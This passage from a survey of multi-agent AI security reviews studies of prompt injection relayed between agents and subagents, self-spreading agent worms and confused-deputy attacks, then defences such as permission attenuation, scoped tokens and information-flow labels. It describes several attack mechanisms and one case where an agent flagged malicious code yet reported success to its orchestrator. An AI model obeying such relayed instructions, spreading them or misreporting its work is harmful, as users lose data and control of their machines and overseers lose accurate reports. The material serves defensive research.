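The researchers conclude that models which resist the first two routes will still run the same malware for a peer. The table supports this only weakly, because they classed a model as vulnerable to a route if even one of up to 18 runs succeeded, so nearly every model failed on every route. Only three models resisted either of the first two routes, and only Llama 4 resisted both.

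Their results for individual prompts are more convincing. The researchers used six versions of the malicious prompt. Claude 4 Opus ran the malware for two of the six when a user sent the prompt, one when the prompt was in a document, and five when another agent sent it. Llama 4 ran the malware for none of the six when the prompt came from a user or a document, and for four when it came from another agent.

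It is less clear that the models trusted other agents more than people. The second agent's only job was to run commands, and its standing instructions said that other agents would invoke it for specific operations. It also received only the command, without the pushy text that accompanied the command on the other routes and may have made those requests look suspicious. A model in the same position might have run the command just as readily for a person.

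The second agent's tools also mattered. When the researchers replaced the command line with a tool meant only to test network connections, the three models they retested still ran the malware by the first two routes, through extra commands attached to the network address. The route through another agent failed because the second agent picked out the address and ignored the extra commands. That route worked again with a different narrow tool, which had an option for running other programs.

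Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, identified another way to make one agent's request look legitimate to the next. They exploited the status reports that agents send to an orchestrator, and they describe the attack as a case of Hardy's confused deputy:

1. A user asks a group of agents to open a file or web page that an attacker wrote.
2. The text looks like an error message, according to which the file has to run as a program before anyone can read it.
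3. The agent that reads files passes the message on as an ordinary report of a problem.
4. The orchestrator tries to solve the problem and tells a second agent to run the file.

The first agent accurately reports what it found, and the orchestrator finds a way around the error, which is useful behavior in other cases. Triedman and colleagues tested three frameworks with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, running each variant ten times. A malicious web page caused the agents to run the attacker's code in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and orchestrator. Ordinary prompt injections worked at most 1% of the time.

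In some runs, an agent spotted the danger, but this didn't stop the attack. One coding agent wrote warnings next to the malicious code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code.

The researchers tested data theft separately, on the one framework that gave agents access to additional data about the user. The agents had to compile a profile with details such as the user's name and social security number, download a program and use it to send the profile to the attacker. The theft succeeded in 3% to 27% of trials when the attack came from a web page and 23% to 65% when it came from a local file. The same agents gave the attacker remote control of the machine in 17% to 62% of trials when the attack came from a web page. Theft was probably harder because it took more steps.

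All these models are now old, so the percentages are only of historical interest. The closest thing to a retest on 2026 models is a study by He and colleagues, which included Claude Code with Opus 4.8, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacker controlled the files of a small software project that the agent had to set up. The attacker had 13 goals, such as stealing a service key or copying data from a remote machine.

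Three known kinds of injection achieved none of the attacker's 13 goals against Claude Code, Codex or Kimi when the hostile instructions stayed in a file that the main agent read. They achieved one goal against each of two other products and at most seven against Gemini CLI. When the main agent handed the harmful task to a subagent, the attacker achieved all 13 goals against all six products. For example, GPT-5.5 refused to start a server with a visible back door when it found the request in a file, but started it when the request arrived as a delegated task.

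He and colleagues attribute this to lost provenance, because a delegated task arrives as a user message. Three of the products can also use a second model to review risky actions. In one test, the reviewer correctly rated an action as high-risk but approved it because it mistook the delegated task for the user's explicit consent.

The attacker had up to ten attempts at each goal, so the attack was less reliable than "all 13" suggests. Without the reviewer, single attempts succeeded 32% of the time against Claude Code and 100% of the time against Codex. The hardest part was getting the main agent to delegate the task. Once it had, the subagent completed the attack in at least 86% of cases. The experiment shows that better resistance to hostile files need not carry over to requests from other agents. But the subagents were newly created, so it doesn't show how a 2026 model would treat a message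 from an independent peer.

### Messages that spread from agent to agent

If a compromised agent can send a second agent a message that gets it to do something, the message can also get the second agent to pass it on. The message then spreads in a similar way to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, except that what gets copied is mostly ordinary language.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe how this works in frameworks where agents keep notes in files and wake up at intervals to look for work:

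1. An attacker posts a message in a channel that an agent reads.
2. The agent writes the message, or a version of it, into one of its own files.
3. At the next scheduled check, the framework loads the file into the model's input.
4. The agent posts the message in a shared channel, where another agent reads it.

In the dangerous pattern, an agent writes hostile text to a file f, the framework later reads f back into the model's input, and the agent then takes a high-risk action A. This sequence can be written W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A, where ≺ means "happens before". Each step is normal by itself, so permissions that govern reading and writing separately do not block the sequence.

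In May 2026 Zha and Wang reported that such a message had spread through three agents in a row in each of three open-source frameworks. They did not name the frameworks because the developers were still working on fixes. The message also crossed from one framework to another through a shared channel. Nobody had to do anything after the first message. In one test, an agent with few permissions passed the message to one that could run programs, which carried out the attacker's instructions. In another, an infected agent read its own system prompt and the files in its workspace and sent them out through an external messaging channel.

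Zha and Wang tested two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both complied 100% of the time. They do not report the number of trials, and both models were already dated in May 2026, so the success rate is of little use, but the study is still good evidence that the mechanism can work in real frameworks. Removing permissions helped, predictably. An agent that could not send messages became infected but did not infect others, while one that could not write files passed the message on without keeping it.

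*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, March 2026) reports more detailed measurements from 2,250 trials on OpenClaw with five models. A trial counted as a success only if the target agent saved the hostile instructions in its configuration file, carried them out after a restart and passed them on during a routine conversation. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax M2.5.

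When an infected agent recommended a malicious skill, 82% of trials succeeded, compared with 55% when it sent the instructions directly and 51% when it shared a link to them. Direct messages also became less effective as agents passed them on, because each agent rewrote the text a little and a coordinator's order could turn into a colleague's suggestion. These chains reached three agents on average. Chains that used a skill averaged 4.8 out of a possible five, because the skill's file stayed the same.

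An agent can spread an attack that it refuses to carry out. Kimi K2.5 saved the attack's instructions in 65% of trials, passed them on in 55%, and executed them in 48%. Anyone who looks only for harmful commands would miss some of the agents that spread the attack.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how fast such an attack would spread. If every agent contacts k others per round and infects a share p of them, one infected agent produces about k × p new infections per round. With k = 5, that gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for the weakest model and 5 × 0.40 = 2 for the strongest. On these assumptions, most of a population of 40,000 OpenClaw agents would soon be infected, even if their owners cleaned up 5% of infections per round.

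The value of p comes from the experiment, but k = 5 and free mixing among all 40,000 agents are assumptions. An assistant that talks only to its owner has k = 0, so it infects no other agents. Agents in a few busy group chats would mostly contact the same few agents, and the spread would slow once those were infected. The projection is best read as a warning about a future in which agents from many owners talk to each other all day.

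OpenClaw already had a sandbox, which isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the computer, and turning it on stopped the attack completely. Zhang and colleagues looked at public OpenClaw configurations and found none that enabled the controls needed to break the cycle.

### From the laboratory to real thefts

A theft by this route needs four things to happen. An agent has to read the attacker's text, it has to pass the request on, a second agent has to comply, and the data has to reach the attacker. The chance of a theft is the product of the four probabilities, each given that the earlier steps have happened. Most of the experiments measured the middle two and arranged the first in advance:

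| Experiment | What the attacker had at the start | What the attacker got |
|---|---|---|
| AppOmni | An account that could file tickets, an administrator who would process one, and agents that needed no approval | The text of a protected ticket |
| Lupinacci and colleagues | A poisoned document in the first agent's library and a second agent that could run commands | Remote control of a test machine |
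| Triedman and colleagues | A user who asked the agents to open the attacker's file or page | Remote control and, in some tests, personal data |
| He and colleagues | A software project that the user wanted to set up, and up to ten attempts per goal | All 13 goals, including stolen keys |
| Zhang and colleagues | One infected agent in a shared channel, and up to three attempts per target | Agents that ran commands and infected others |
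| Zha and Wang | Access to a channel that the agents read | Files from an agent's workspace |

Some of these starting points are easy to get. Many companies let any employee file a ticket, and anyone can publish a software project. Others are much less common, such as a channel where agents with different owners read each other's messages and can edit their own configuration. The ServiceNow and coding-agent results therefore seem more relevant to an ordinary firm today than the results on self-spreading messages.

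None of these studies reports a theft from a real organisation. The Cline incident came close to this pattern, if the thief did get the publishing credential through the bot that answered issue reports. But the deputy was an ordinary build job that followed fixed steps, so the attacker did not have to persuade a second agent.

The s1ngularity malware was already running with the user's permissions and could have read the same files as the coding agents it used, so those agents were not confused deputies in Hardy's sense. They saved the attackers work but gave them no extra authority. The agents in AISI's hacking exercise influenced one another, but no attacker was involved.

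The lack of reported victims is weaker evidence of safety here than for most kinds of theft, because this kind can look like routine work. In the ServiceNow test, the agents acted with the administrator's permissions, so a log that recorded only the account would show an administrator reading one ticket and editing another.

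## Permission boundaries and their limits

In AppOmni's test, the agent that copied the protected ticket could open it because it ran with the administrator's rights. If its rights had covered only the new ticket, the attacker would have gained nothing from the hostile text. A *permission boundary* is a limit, enforced by software outside the model, on what an agent can do. It reduces what a tricked agent can do, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from tricking the agent.

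### Why the boundary has to be outside the model

A permission boundary takes effect after the model has produced its output, unlike an instruction in the system prompt. The framework checks each tool request against a stored list of what that agent may do, and runs the tool only if the list allows the request. The model cannot edit the list, so neither can an attacker who controls the model's output.

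Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, propose a test for any system of agents. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and ask whether the agent is still limited to what someone has delegated to it. A system that is safe only while the model resists injection fails the test.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) introduces CapScope, a boundary of this kind for coding agents. In the paper's example, a developer asks an orchestrator to fix some failing tests. One subagent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker has planted a request in the test output, disguised as an official notice, to change a security key in the code. The subagent that runs the tests may try to obey, but CapScope blocks the attempt because that subagent has no permission to edit code. A single list of permissions for the whole task would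 not have blocked this, because the task requires editing code.

The researchers tested CapScope on five repair tasks, with hostile text in five places, such as the project's documentation or a comment in the code. The attacker's action ran in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under three alternatives that did not give each agent its own permissions. The agents completed 68 of 75 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 with the alternatives. The difference in successful attacks is large, but five tasks are too few to show how often CapScope would interfere with ordinary work.

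CapScope still has gaps. A subagent that is allowed to run tests also runs any code the tests load, and that code can do anything the operating system allows. Search commands can also read files outside the folders that the subagent is allowed to open with its file tool. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend also running the agents in a sandbox.

### Least privilege for subagents

*Least privilege* is the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. For a subagent, it can be written as

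authority(child) ⊆ authority(parent) ∩ needs(task)

where ⊆ means "is contained in" and ∩ means "the overlap of". The rule combines two limits:

- **The parent's authority.** If a child could have a right that its parent lacks, any agent able to create subagents could gain that right by creating a child and telling it what to do. No limit on the parent would then mean anything.
- **The needs of the task.** A right that the task doesn't require contributes nothing to the work, but an attacker who compromises the child can use it.

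Suppose Anna's orchestrator can read her whole mailbox and send mail, and it creates a subagent to copy invoice totals into a spreadsheet. The subagent needs access to the invoice folder and the spreadsheet. If the orchestrator has no access to the spreadsheet, the subagent gets access only to the invoice folder, and a person has to grant access to the spreadsheet. The subagent does not get the orchestrator's right to send mail, because the task does not require it.

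Attenuation, the rule that a child agent's authority must stay within its parent's, holds along a whole delegation chain. If a child's authority is within its parent's, and a grandchild's is within the child's, then the grandchild's is also within the parent's. The same reasoning extends to any number of agents, so spawning more agents cannot produce a right that the first agent lacked. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves this and describes what real software must do for the proof to apply. Each credential has to contain the actual limits, not just a name for them, and the software that checks requests has to be able to evaluate those limits. If several subagents share an allowance, such as a maximum number of emails, the software also has to prevent two of them from using the same part of it.

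Software also needs a way to tell whether one right is narrower than another. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that this ordering depends on the field of work. Access to one mail folder is clearly narrower than access to the whole mailbox, but whether "answer supplier questions" is narrower than "help with purchasing" is much less clear.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) makes the comparison easier by dividing a grant into five parts: its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, and the number of further delegations allowed. A child agent's purpose must be the same as its parent's or narrower. Its data, operations and destinations must be among the parent's, and its number of further delegations must be smaller. In the paper's example, an orchestrator summarises a confidential contract and may send results to the user or to internal systems. It can create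 a formatter that may send text only to the user. If it requests a formatter that can also send text to an outside web address, the software rejects the request before the formatter receives any work.

A grant also needs an expiry time, so that a forgotten subagent eventually loses its access. A *depth limit* restricts how many levels of further delegation are allowed. With a limit of two, Anna's orchestrator can create a subagent that creates its own subagents, but those can't create any more.

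Revoking an agent's access has to cut off every agent below it too, or a subagent could keep working after its parent lost access. *AGENTCAP* (2026) does this by checking the whole chain on every request, from the agent making the request back to the original grant, and refusing the request if anyone has revoked a grant in that chain. Withdrawing the orchestrator's grant therefore blocks the next request from every agent below it.

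*L3M* (2026) goes further and shuts down an agent's descendants along with the agent. It also limits the right to create subagents. An agent can be barred from creating them, allowed to create only subagents that end when the call that started them ends, or allowed to create lasting ones. The middle setting would suit Anna's invoice subagent, which isn't needed after its job is done.

When a parent agent requests too many permissions for a subagent, *L3M* refuses the whole request, whereas CapScope removes the excess permissions and starts the subagent with the rest. Refusal makes an unusual request easier to notice, but it also stops the work when the parent's model requests too much by mistake.

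### Who decides what a task needs

The framework can look up the parent's authority, but someone or something has to judge what the task needs. If the parent's model makes this judgement after reading a hostile email, the attacker can influence the result. A compromised orchestrator could list permission to send mail as a requirement for sorting invoices. Attenuation would not stop the orchestrator from passing on that permission, because the orchestrator already has it.

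CapScope reduces this risk by capping a task's permissions before any agent opens a file. A separate model call predicts which files and commands the task will need, using only the developer's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary code checks the prediction and fixes it as the maximum for the whole task. A hostile file can still influence how the orchestrator divides these permissions among its subagents, but it cannot add to them.

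Other systems rely on lists that people write in advance. In *Metis* (2026), a subagent gets only the tools that its parent has, its role permits and the particular request names, minus any that its role forbids. But a missing list counts as no restriction, so if nobody writes any lists, the subagent gets all of its parent's tools. *Metis* can also give a subagent a separate copy of the code to work on, which protects the original files but does not restrict access to the network or credentials.

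*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that a subagent in OpenCode inherits only its parent's prohibitions, so a limit carries over only if someone has written it as a prohibition. If a user lets subagents create further subagents, OpenCode also sets no numerical limit on how many levels deep this can go.

### Credentials that carry the limits

A permission list inside the agent framework restricts only the requests that go through the framework. A mail server run by another company can check only the credential that comes with a request, so the credential itself should contain the limits.

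The simplest way to give a subagent access is to share its parent's key. The server then cannot tell the two apart, so the subagent can do everything its parent can, and the server's log attributes the subagent's actions to the parent. Nobody can cancel the subagent's access without cancelling the parent's too. Giving each agent a separate credential solves these problems, but a system that creates subagents every few minutes must issue credentials automatically.

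*OAuth* is a widely used standard that lets a program access someone's account without their password. The program presents a token, a piece of data that shows what access it has. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define an extension called token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. For Anna's invoice subagent, it could work like this:

1. Anna logs in, and the orchestrator receives a token for her mailbox.
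2. The orchestrator creates the subagent. The framework sends Anna's token and a token that identifies the subagent to an authorisation server, and asks for access to the invoice folder.
3. The server checks whether the subagent may act for Anna. If so, it issues a new token that covers only that folder and expires after a few minutes.
4. The subagent presents the new token to the mail server.

The new token can use either *impersonation* or *delegation*. An impersonation token names only Anna, so the mail server cannot detect that an agent is involved. A delegation token names Anna as the person and the subagent as the current actor. If the subagent passes work to another agent through a further exchange, the next token can name both agents, with the earlier one nested inside the record of the later one to keep a history of who acted for whom.

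This history helps an investigator but does little to stop an attack. The standard requires services to ignore earlier actors when they decide whether to allow a request, so a mail server that follows it cannot refuse a request on the grounds that it passed through an agent that reads strangers' email. The standard also does not require the new token to have narrower permissions than the old one, though it allows this, and cancelling the old token does not automatically cancel the new one. McGuinness (2026) adds that existing standards have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token, and proposes one in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*.

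Token exchange also requires a request to the authorisation server for every new subagent. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose holder can narrow its permissions without contacting anyone. The token relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work out the key from the code.

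1. The mail service has a secret key K. It creates a token with a random identifier N and the signature s₀ = HMAC(K, N), and gives both to the orchestrator.
2. The orchestrator adds the condition c₁, "invoice folder only", and computes a new signature, s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁). It gives the subagent N, c₁ and s₁, but not s₀.
3. The subagent can add its own condition c₂, "read only", and compute s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂) before it passes the token on.
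4. When a request arrives, the mail service starts from K and recomputes the signatures. It accepts the request only if the last signature matches and the request meets every condition.

The subagent cannot remove the condition "invoice folder only" because it would need s₀, which it cannot compute from s₁. It can add conditions, but these can never widen its access because a request has to meet all of them. A condition can set an expiry time or require fresh proof from another service that nobody has revoked the token.

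| | Parent's key | Token exchange | Macaroon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can narrow the subagent's access** | Nobody | The authorisation server | The parent |
| **Whether the service knows which agent is acting** | No | Yes, with delegation | Only if a condition requires proof of identity |
| **How to stop only the subagent** | Impossible | Let its token expire, or cancel it if the server supports this | Let its token expire, or require a fresh revocation check |

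Anyone who steals a macaroon can use it within its conditions, unless a condition ties it to a particular user or device. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the service checking the conditions must also be able to interpret them. A mail server can enforce "invoice folder only", but not "only for sorting invoices". Okta, a company that sells identity software, says no major identity provider supports macaroons natively.

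A narrow token also does not restrict a subagent that can find a broader one. In OpenClaw, for example, a subagent could ignore its narrow token and use a credential from the shared store.

### A registry of each subagent's rights

Many of an agent's actions, such as running a local program or stopping another agent, never involve an outside service that could check a token. Cai and colleagues propose to control these actions with an *Agent Capability Registry*, a central record of what each agent may do.

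When an agent creates a subagent b, the framework records two lists. One contains the tools and services that b's role permits, written τ(ρ(b)) in the spawning model. The other contains what b may do to other agents, such as creating or stopping them. A parent cannot grant any permission it lacks. The framework checks every request from b against the lists and denies anything that isn't on them.

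The registry would have stopped two of the attacks that Cai and colleagues demonstrated on OpenClaw. The subagent that ran a program disguised as a music file would not have had the command line on its list. The subagent that stopped its sibling would also have failed, because an agent may stop only its own children.

Nobody can change the lists after the subagent starts, so an attacker cannot widen them. But the subagent's owner cannot narrow them either without stopping the subagent and creating a new one. The researchers prove that a subagent's access stays within its recorded list. This follows almost directly from the framework checking every request, and it doesn't show that the list is right. A compromised orchestrator that can send mail could still create a subagent in a role that sends mail.

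### What frameworks and standards already provide

Dantuluri and Sundi examined how far existing software meets these needs. They ran LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, with a scripted agent in place of a model. They also inspected the code of two similar toolkits, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol. They rated all four, and then nine existing standards, against eight requirements. Their ratings for three of the standards show how the strengths differ. SPIFFE, one of the three, gives each running program an identity that others can verify.

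| Requirement | Token exchange | Macaroons | SPIFFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every grant traces back to a person | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Delegation can only narrow authority | Partly | Yes | No |
| A stolen token is useless to anyone else | No | Partly | Yes |
| Credentials expire quickly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | No | No | Yes |
| Revocation takes effect promptly | No | Partly | Partly |
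| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | Partly | No | No |
| Software outside the model makes the decision | No | Yes | No |

The researchers conclude that no single standard is enough and that developers need to combine them. But their full table shows that none of the nine standards fully provides prompt revocation or a complete log, so even a developer who combined all nine would have to build those parts separately.

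LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements by default. None is presented as an access-control system, so this is a gap for developers to fill rather than a defect in the toolkits. The Model Context Protocol fully met only the requirement for short-lived credentials, and it has no rule that authority must narrow with each delegation. Some of these ratings are debatable, and the protocol's ratings for key changes, revocation and logging differ between the paper's two tables.

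Real installations may fall short of the standards. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, in which more than 40% offered tools without authentication. All 119 servers with OAuth that Zhou's team tested had at least one authentication flaw.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program that checks every tool call and issues a token with narrower permissions each time an agent delegates a task. It blocked all four kinds of attack they tried, including the use of a stolen token and the misuse of a compromised subagent. It rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised subagent could take 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 if it had its parent's key. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second, negligible next to the time a model takes to respond.

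The overhead figure is encouraging, but the protection figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers chose both the number of possible actions and the size of the tasks, so the ratio of 1.5 to 8,100 reflects their test environment. The useful result is that the subagent's reach depended on its task and did not grow with the size of the system. The tests used no live model, so they don't show whether agents could still do their jobs. The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they did not release the broker for others to test.

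### How two limited subagents can leak a secret

Data can leak even when each subagent has only the permissions it needs. Suppose a stranger reports a bug on a public page that Anna's firm maintains for its software, and a developer asks an orchestrator to find the cause and post a reply. The orchestrator creates two subagents, a reader that can only read the firm's private code repository and a poster that can only comment on that page. Both lose their access after ten minutes, and neither can create more agents.

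1. The stranger's report asks for the contents of a settings file as part of any diagnosis. The orchestrator passes the report to the reader.
2. The reader opens the settings file, which is in the repository and contains a password. It includes the contents in its diagnosis.
3. The orchestrator tells the poster to publish the diagnosis.
4. The poster publishes it, and the stranger reads the password on the public page.

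Every permission check succeeds, as with Anna's reader and sender. The checks determine whether an agent may take an action, but they don't trace where the text it sends came from.

CapScope can let an orchestrator grant permissions that the orchestrator cannot use itself, but that would not stop the leak, because Anna's orchestrator relayed the contract even though it could not open or send mail.

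In a diagram of the system, each agent, shared file and memory store is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another wherever text can pass between them. Data can leave if a path of arrows leads from an agent that can read the secret to an agent that can send data out of the system, or if a single agent can do both. Attenuation reduces what each agent can do, but it does not remove arrows between agents. A diagram that omits a shared folder can miss a path.

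A path makes a leak possible but not certain, because every agent along it has to pass the secret on. In the OMNI-LEAK experiment, Naik and colleagues tested whether a strong orchestrator would prevent a leak. They used Claude Sonnet 4, which had resisted all their attacks on the original group of agents, as the orchestrator and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini for the subagents. Data leaked about once in every 6 to 16 user questions. The weaker model had paraphrased the hostile instruction, so the orchestrator never saw a clear sign of the attack.

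Even a low leak rate can matter when many people use a system. Naik and colleagues calculate that if one question in 500 causes a leak, a company of 100 people could lose data within five days. The calculation assumes that each person asks about one question a day and that the hostile text is present each time.

### Rules against dangerous combinations

A framework can also forbid certain combinations of actions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that keeps one history of actions for a whole session, including those of subagents. If a rule forbids reading confidential data and then sending something outside, and one agent has read such data, the system blocks another agent from sending. Each delegation narrows permissions and can add forbidden combinations but not remove them, so a subagent cannot escape a rule that applied to its parent.

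Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can result in theft if the list of forbidden combinations is complete, meaning that for each kind of theft it includes a combination the theft requires. In InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 simulated attacks, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. The full list did little against attacks that needed only a single permitted action, and 60.4% of the 510 attacks of other kinds still worked.

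A further test used AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool request directly into each run, so the result did not depend on whether the model could resist the attack. Between 75% and 100% of attempted data thefts succeeded without the defence, depending on the setting, and none succeeded with it. The checks took less than a quarter of a millisecond in 99% of cases.

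These results are good evidence that rules outside the model can stop theft by a fully compromised agent, but they are weaker evidence about delegation because AgentDojo and InjecAgent test single agents. Progent, which limits an agent's individual tool calls, also reduced the rate of successful attacks to zero in a comparison on AgentDojo. Muruaga tested delegation separately in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps. The software made the expected decision in all of them, which shows that it follows its own rules but not how real subagents would behave.

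The history also covers only one session, so the rule doesn't apply if one agent reads a secret and saves it in a file today, and another agent sends the file tomorrow. This was the only one of the 24 attack variants Muruaga designed that got through.

### Narrower tasks and lost usefulness

A defender of least privilege could reply that the reader's task was too broad. If the bug affected one part of the program, the reader needed only that part of the repository, and with access limited to that part, it could not have opened the settings file. The poster's task could have been narrower too. If it could choose only among four fixed replies, such as "fixed" or "we need more information", each post would carry at most two bits, and an attacker would need at least 128 posts to obtain a 256-bit key.

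This is a good argument for narrow tasks, as long as they remove the secret from the start of a path or cut the path. Shortening a path does not help by itself. A single agent that can both read the repository and post in public has the shortest possible path, and no other agent has a chance to notice that something is wrong.

Narrow tasks also make agents less useful. A fixed reply cannot explain to a customer what caused the bug. An agent reading files may not know which ones matter until it has looked at several, so a limit set beforehand may exclude the one it needs. CapScope can ask the user to approve an extra permission in such cases, but Bouras and colleagues turned this off in their experiment, so its success rate doesn't show how often users would have to answer these requests.

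Muruaga's experiment gives a rough idea of how much restrictions reduce task completion, although it measures the whole set of controls and not narrow tasks alone. Across 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed fell by 13.9 percentage points under the strictest settings, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person who approved high-impact actions. Under the strictest settings, the completion rate fell from 68.8% to 50.0% for banking tasks, but only from 59.8% to 55.7% for travel tasks. CapScope's loss may have been smaller because code repairs are fairly predictable, since a request and a list of file names often show which files an agent will need.

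Some tasks require an agent to read confidential data and send it outside the firm, such as when Anna asks her assistant to send a supplier its contract. Least privilege allows both actions because the task requires them. Muruaga's system also allows a normally forbidden pair of actions if the user's declared task explicitly calls for both. An injection could then change the recipient or add a second contract without breaking any rule about which kinds of action the agents may combine. To prevent that, the software would have to track which data may go to which recipient, or a person would have to check the message before it is sent.

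## Controlling where data may flow

A limit on actions determines what an agent may do, such as reading a folder or sending an email, while a limit on flows determines which data may reach which people. For example, a limit on flows could let Anna's assistant send a supplier's contract to that supplier but to no one else.

### The confinement problem

The problem long predates AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program needs the data to do its work, but the customer wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the *confinement problem*. He pointed out that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves the customer with no evidence.

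He sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

- *Storage channels*: the program writes the data somewhere its owner can read it later, such as a file.
- *Legitimate channels*: the program hides the data in something it is supposed to send. Lampson's example is the bill for its services, since the owner gets a copy.
- *Covert channels*: the program uses something that was never meant to carry information. For example, it can vary how hard it works the computer, and another program can read the message from changes in the machine's speed.

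An agent can leak data by saving it in shared memory, hiding it in an email it has good reason to write, or encoding it in the timing of its web requests.

The simplest way to confine a program is to forbid it from calling any other program, but Lampson considered this impractical. Under his alternative, which he called *transitivity*, any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. For agents, this means a subagent has to work under the same restrictions as the agent that gave it the data. Lampson also required that a confined program keep no information from one call to the next, a rule that an agent with a memory breaks by design.

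### Secrecy labels and trust labels

A common way to control flows is to label data and check the labels before any data leaves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that does this for agents. Each item has a secrecy label, which lists the people who may read it, and a trust label, which records whether an outsider could have influenced it.

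When an agent combines two items x and y, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind:

readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A result computed from two inputs counts as trusted only if both inputs are trusted. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Before the agent sends anything, software outside the model makes two checks:

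1. Everyone who would receive the data must be on its list of readers.
2. The decision to send must depend only on trusted text.

The first check limits what an attacker can steal, but an injection could still make the agent send an unwanted message to someone allowed to read it. The second check stops the injection from triggering the message. Used alone, the second check would let a user send a secret to an outsider, on the assumption that the user meant to.

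These checks would stop the leak in which a stranger's bug report gets a password published through two subagents, a reader and a poster. The labels would develop like this:

| Text | Who may read it | Could an outsider have influenced it? |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's bug report | Everyone | Yes |
| The settings file with the password | The firm's developers | No |
| The reader's diagnosis | The firm's developers | Yes |
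| The orchestrator's job for the poster | The firm's developers | Yes |

The poster then asks to publish the diagnosis on a page that everyone can read. The software blocks the request because most of those people are not developers at the firm, even though the poster has permission to comment and never opened the settings file. The labels keep the password from leaving the system, but they do not stop it from passing through three agents first.

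The software would also block an honest diagnosis from being published, since that too draws on private code. Removing the restriction is called *declassification*, and it requires someone with the authority to do it. Here the developer could read the diagnosis and approve it for publication.

### Keeping labels attached

Labels are only useful if they follow the data everywhere, even into a summary of the settings file that shares no sentences with the original. The framework can't rely on the model's output to identify which parts of the input were used, because an attacker may control that output. The safe assumption is that every output depends on the whole input, so each output gets the combined label of everything the model has read.

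*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies this idea to confidential records. Its software keeps a list of every record an agent has encountered and gives those records to a checker along with the outgoing text. The checker can therefore catch a paraphrase or a partly deleted record, which a filter that receives only the outgoing text could miss.

The framework also has to store a label with each note in shared memory and apply that label to any agent that later reads the note. This would close the gap in Muruaga's system, whose history of actions ended with the session, because a label stored with a file would remain in later sessions.

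A new subagent has to start with its parent's label, because the parent wrote its task. Otherwise, an agent that had read a secret could escape its restrictions by putting the secret in a new subagent's instructions. Subagents can still have tools. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a subagent can use tools normally until it reads untrusted data, after which its label determines which calls it may make.

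### When everything becomes secret

An agent's input keeps growing during a task, so its label can only become more restrictive. Researchers call this *label creep*. If Anna's assistant opens a payroll file, everything it writes for the rest of the session counts as payroll data, including a note to a supplier about delivery times. A single email from a stranger makes the whole conversation untrusted. If a firm labels everything secret, its agents have the same problem from the start, and they are safe only because they can't send anything.

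Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo to measure how much controlling data flow reduces an agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. They tested GPT-4o, now an old model. The table shows the percentage of these tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Type of task | No checks | One label for the whole conversation | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
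| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks by hiding restricted data from the model. When a tool returns a stranger's email, the framework stores the text and shows the model only a name for it. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the email, so the conversation stays trusted. If the task depends on something in the email, such as whether it contains a meeting request, a second model with no tools reads it and can answer only yes or no. An attacker might control that answer, but would find it hard to send the first model an instruction through a yes or no.

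Travel tasks were the exception because most of them used tools that the checks allowed anyway, so hiding the data only made the work harder. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's result on these tasks rose from 41% to 68%, which suggests that hiding data would reduce newer models' results less.

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the agent with no checks and none against the agent with either kind of label checking. But they had labelled a type of data as untrusted whenever at least one attack in the test used it. The result therefore shows that the checks work if the labels are right, but not that a firm could label its own data correctly without knowing in advance where the attacks would come from.

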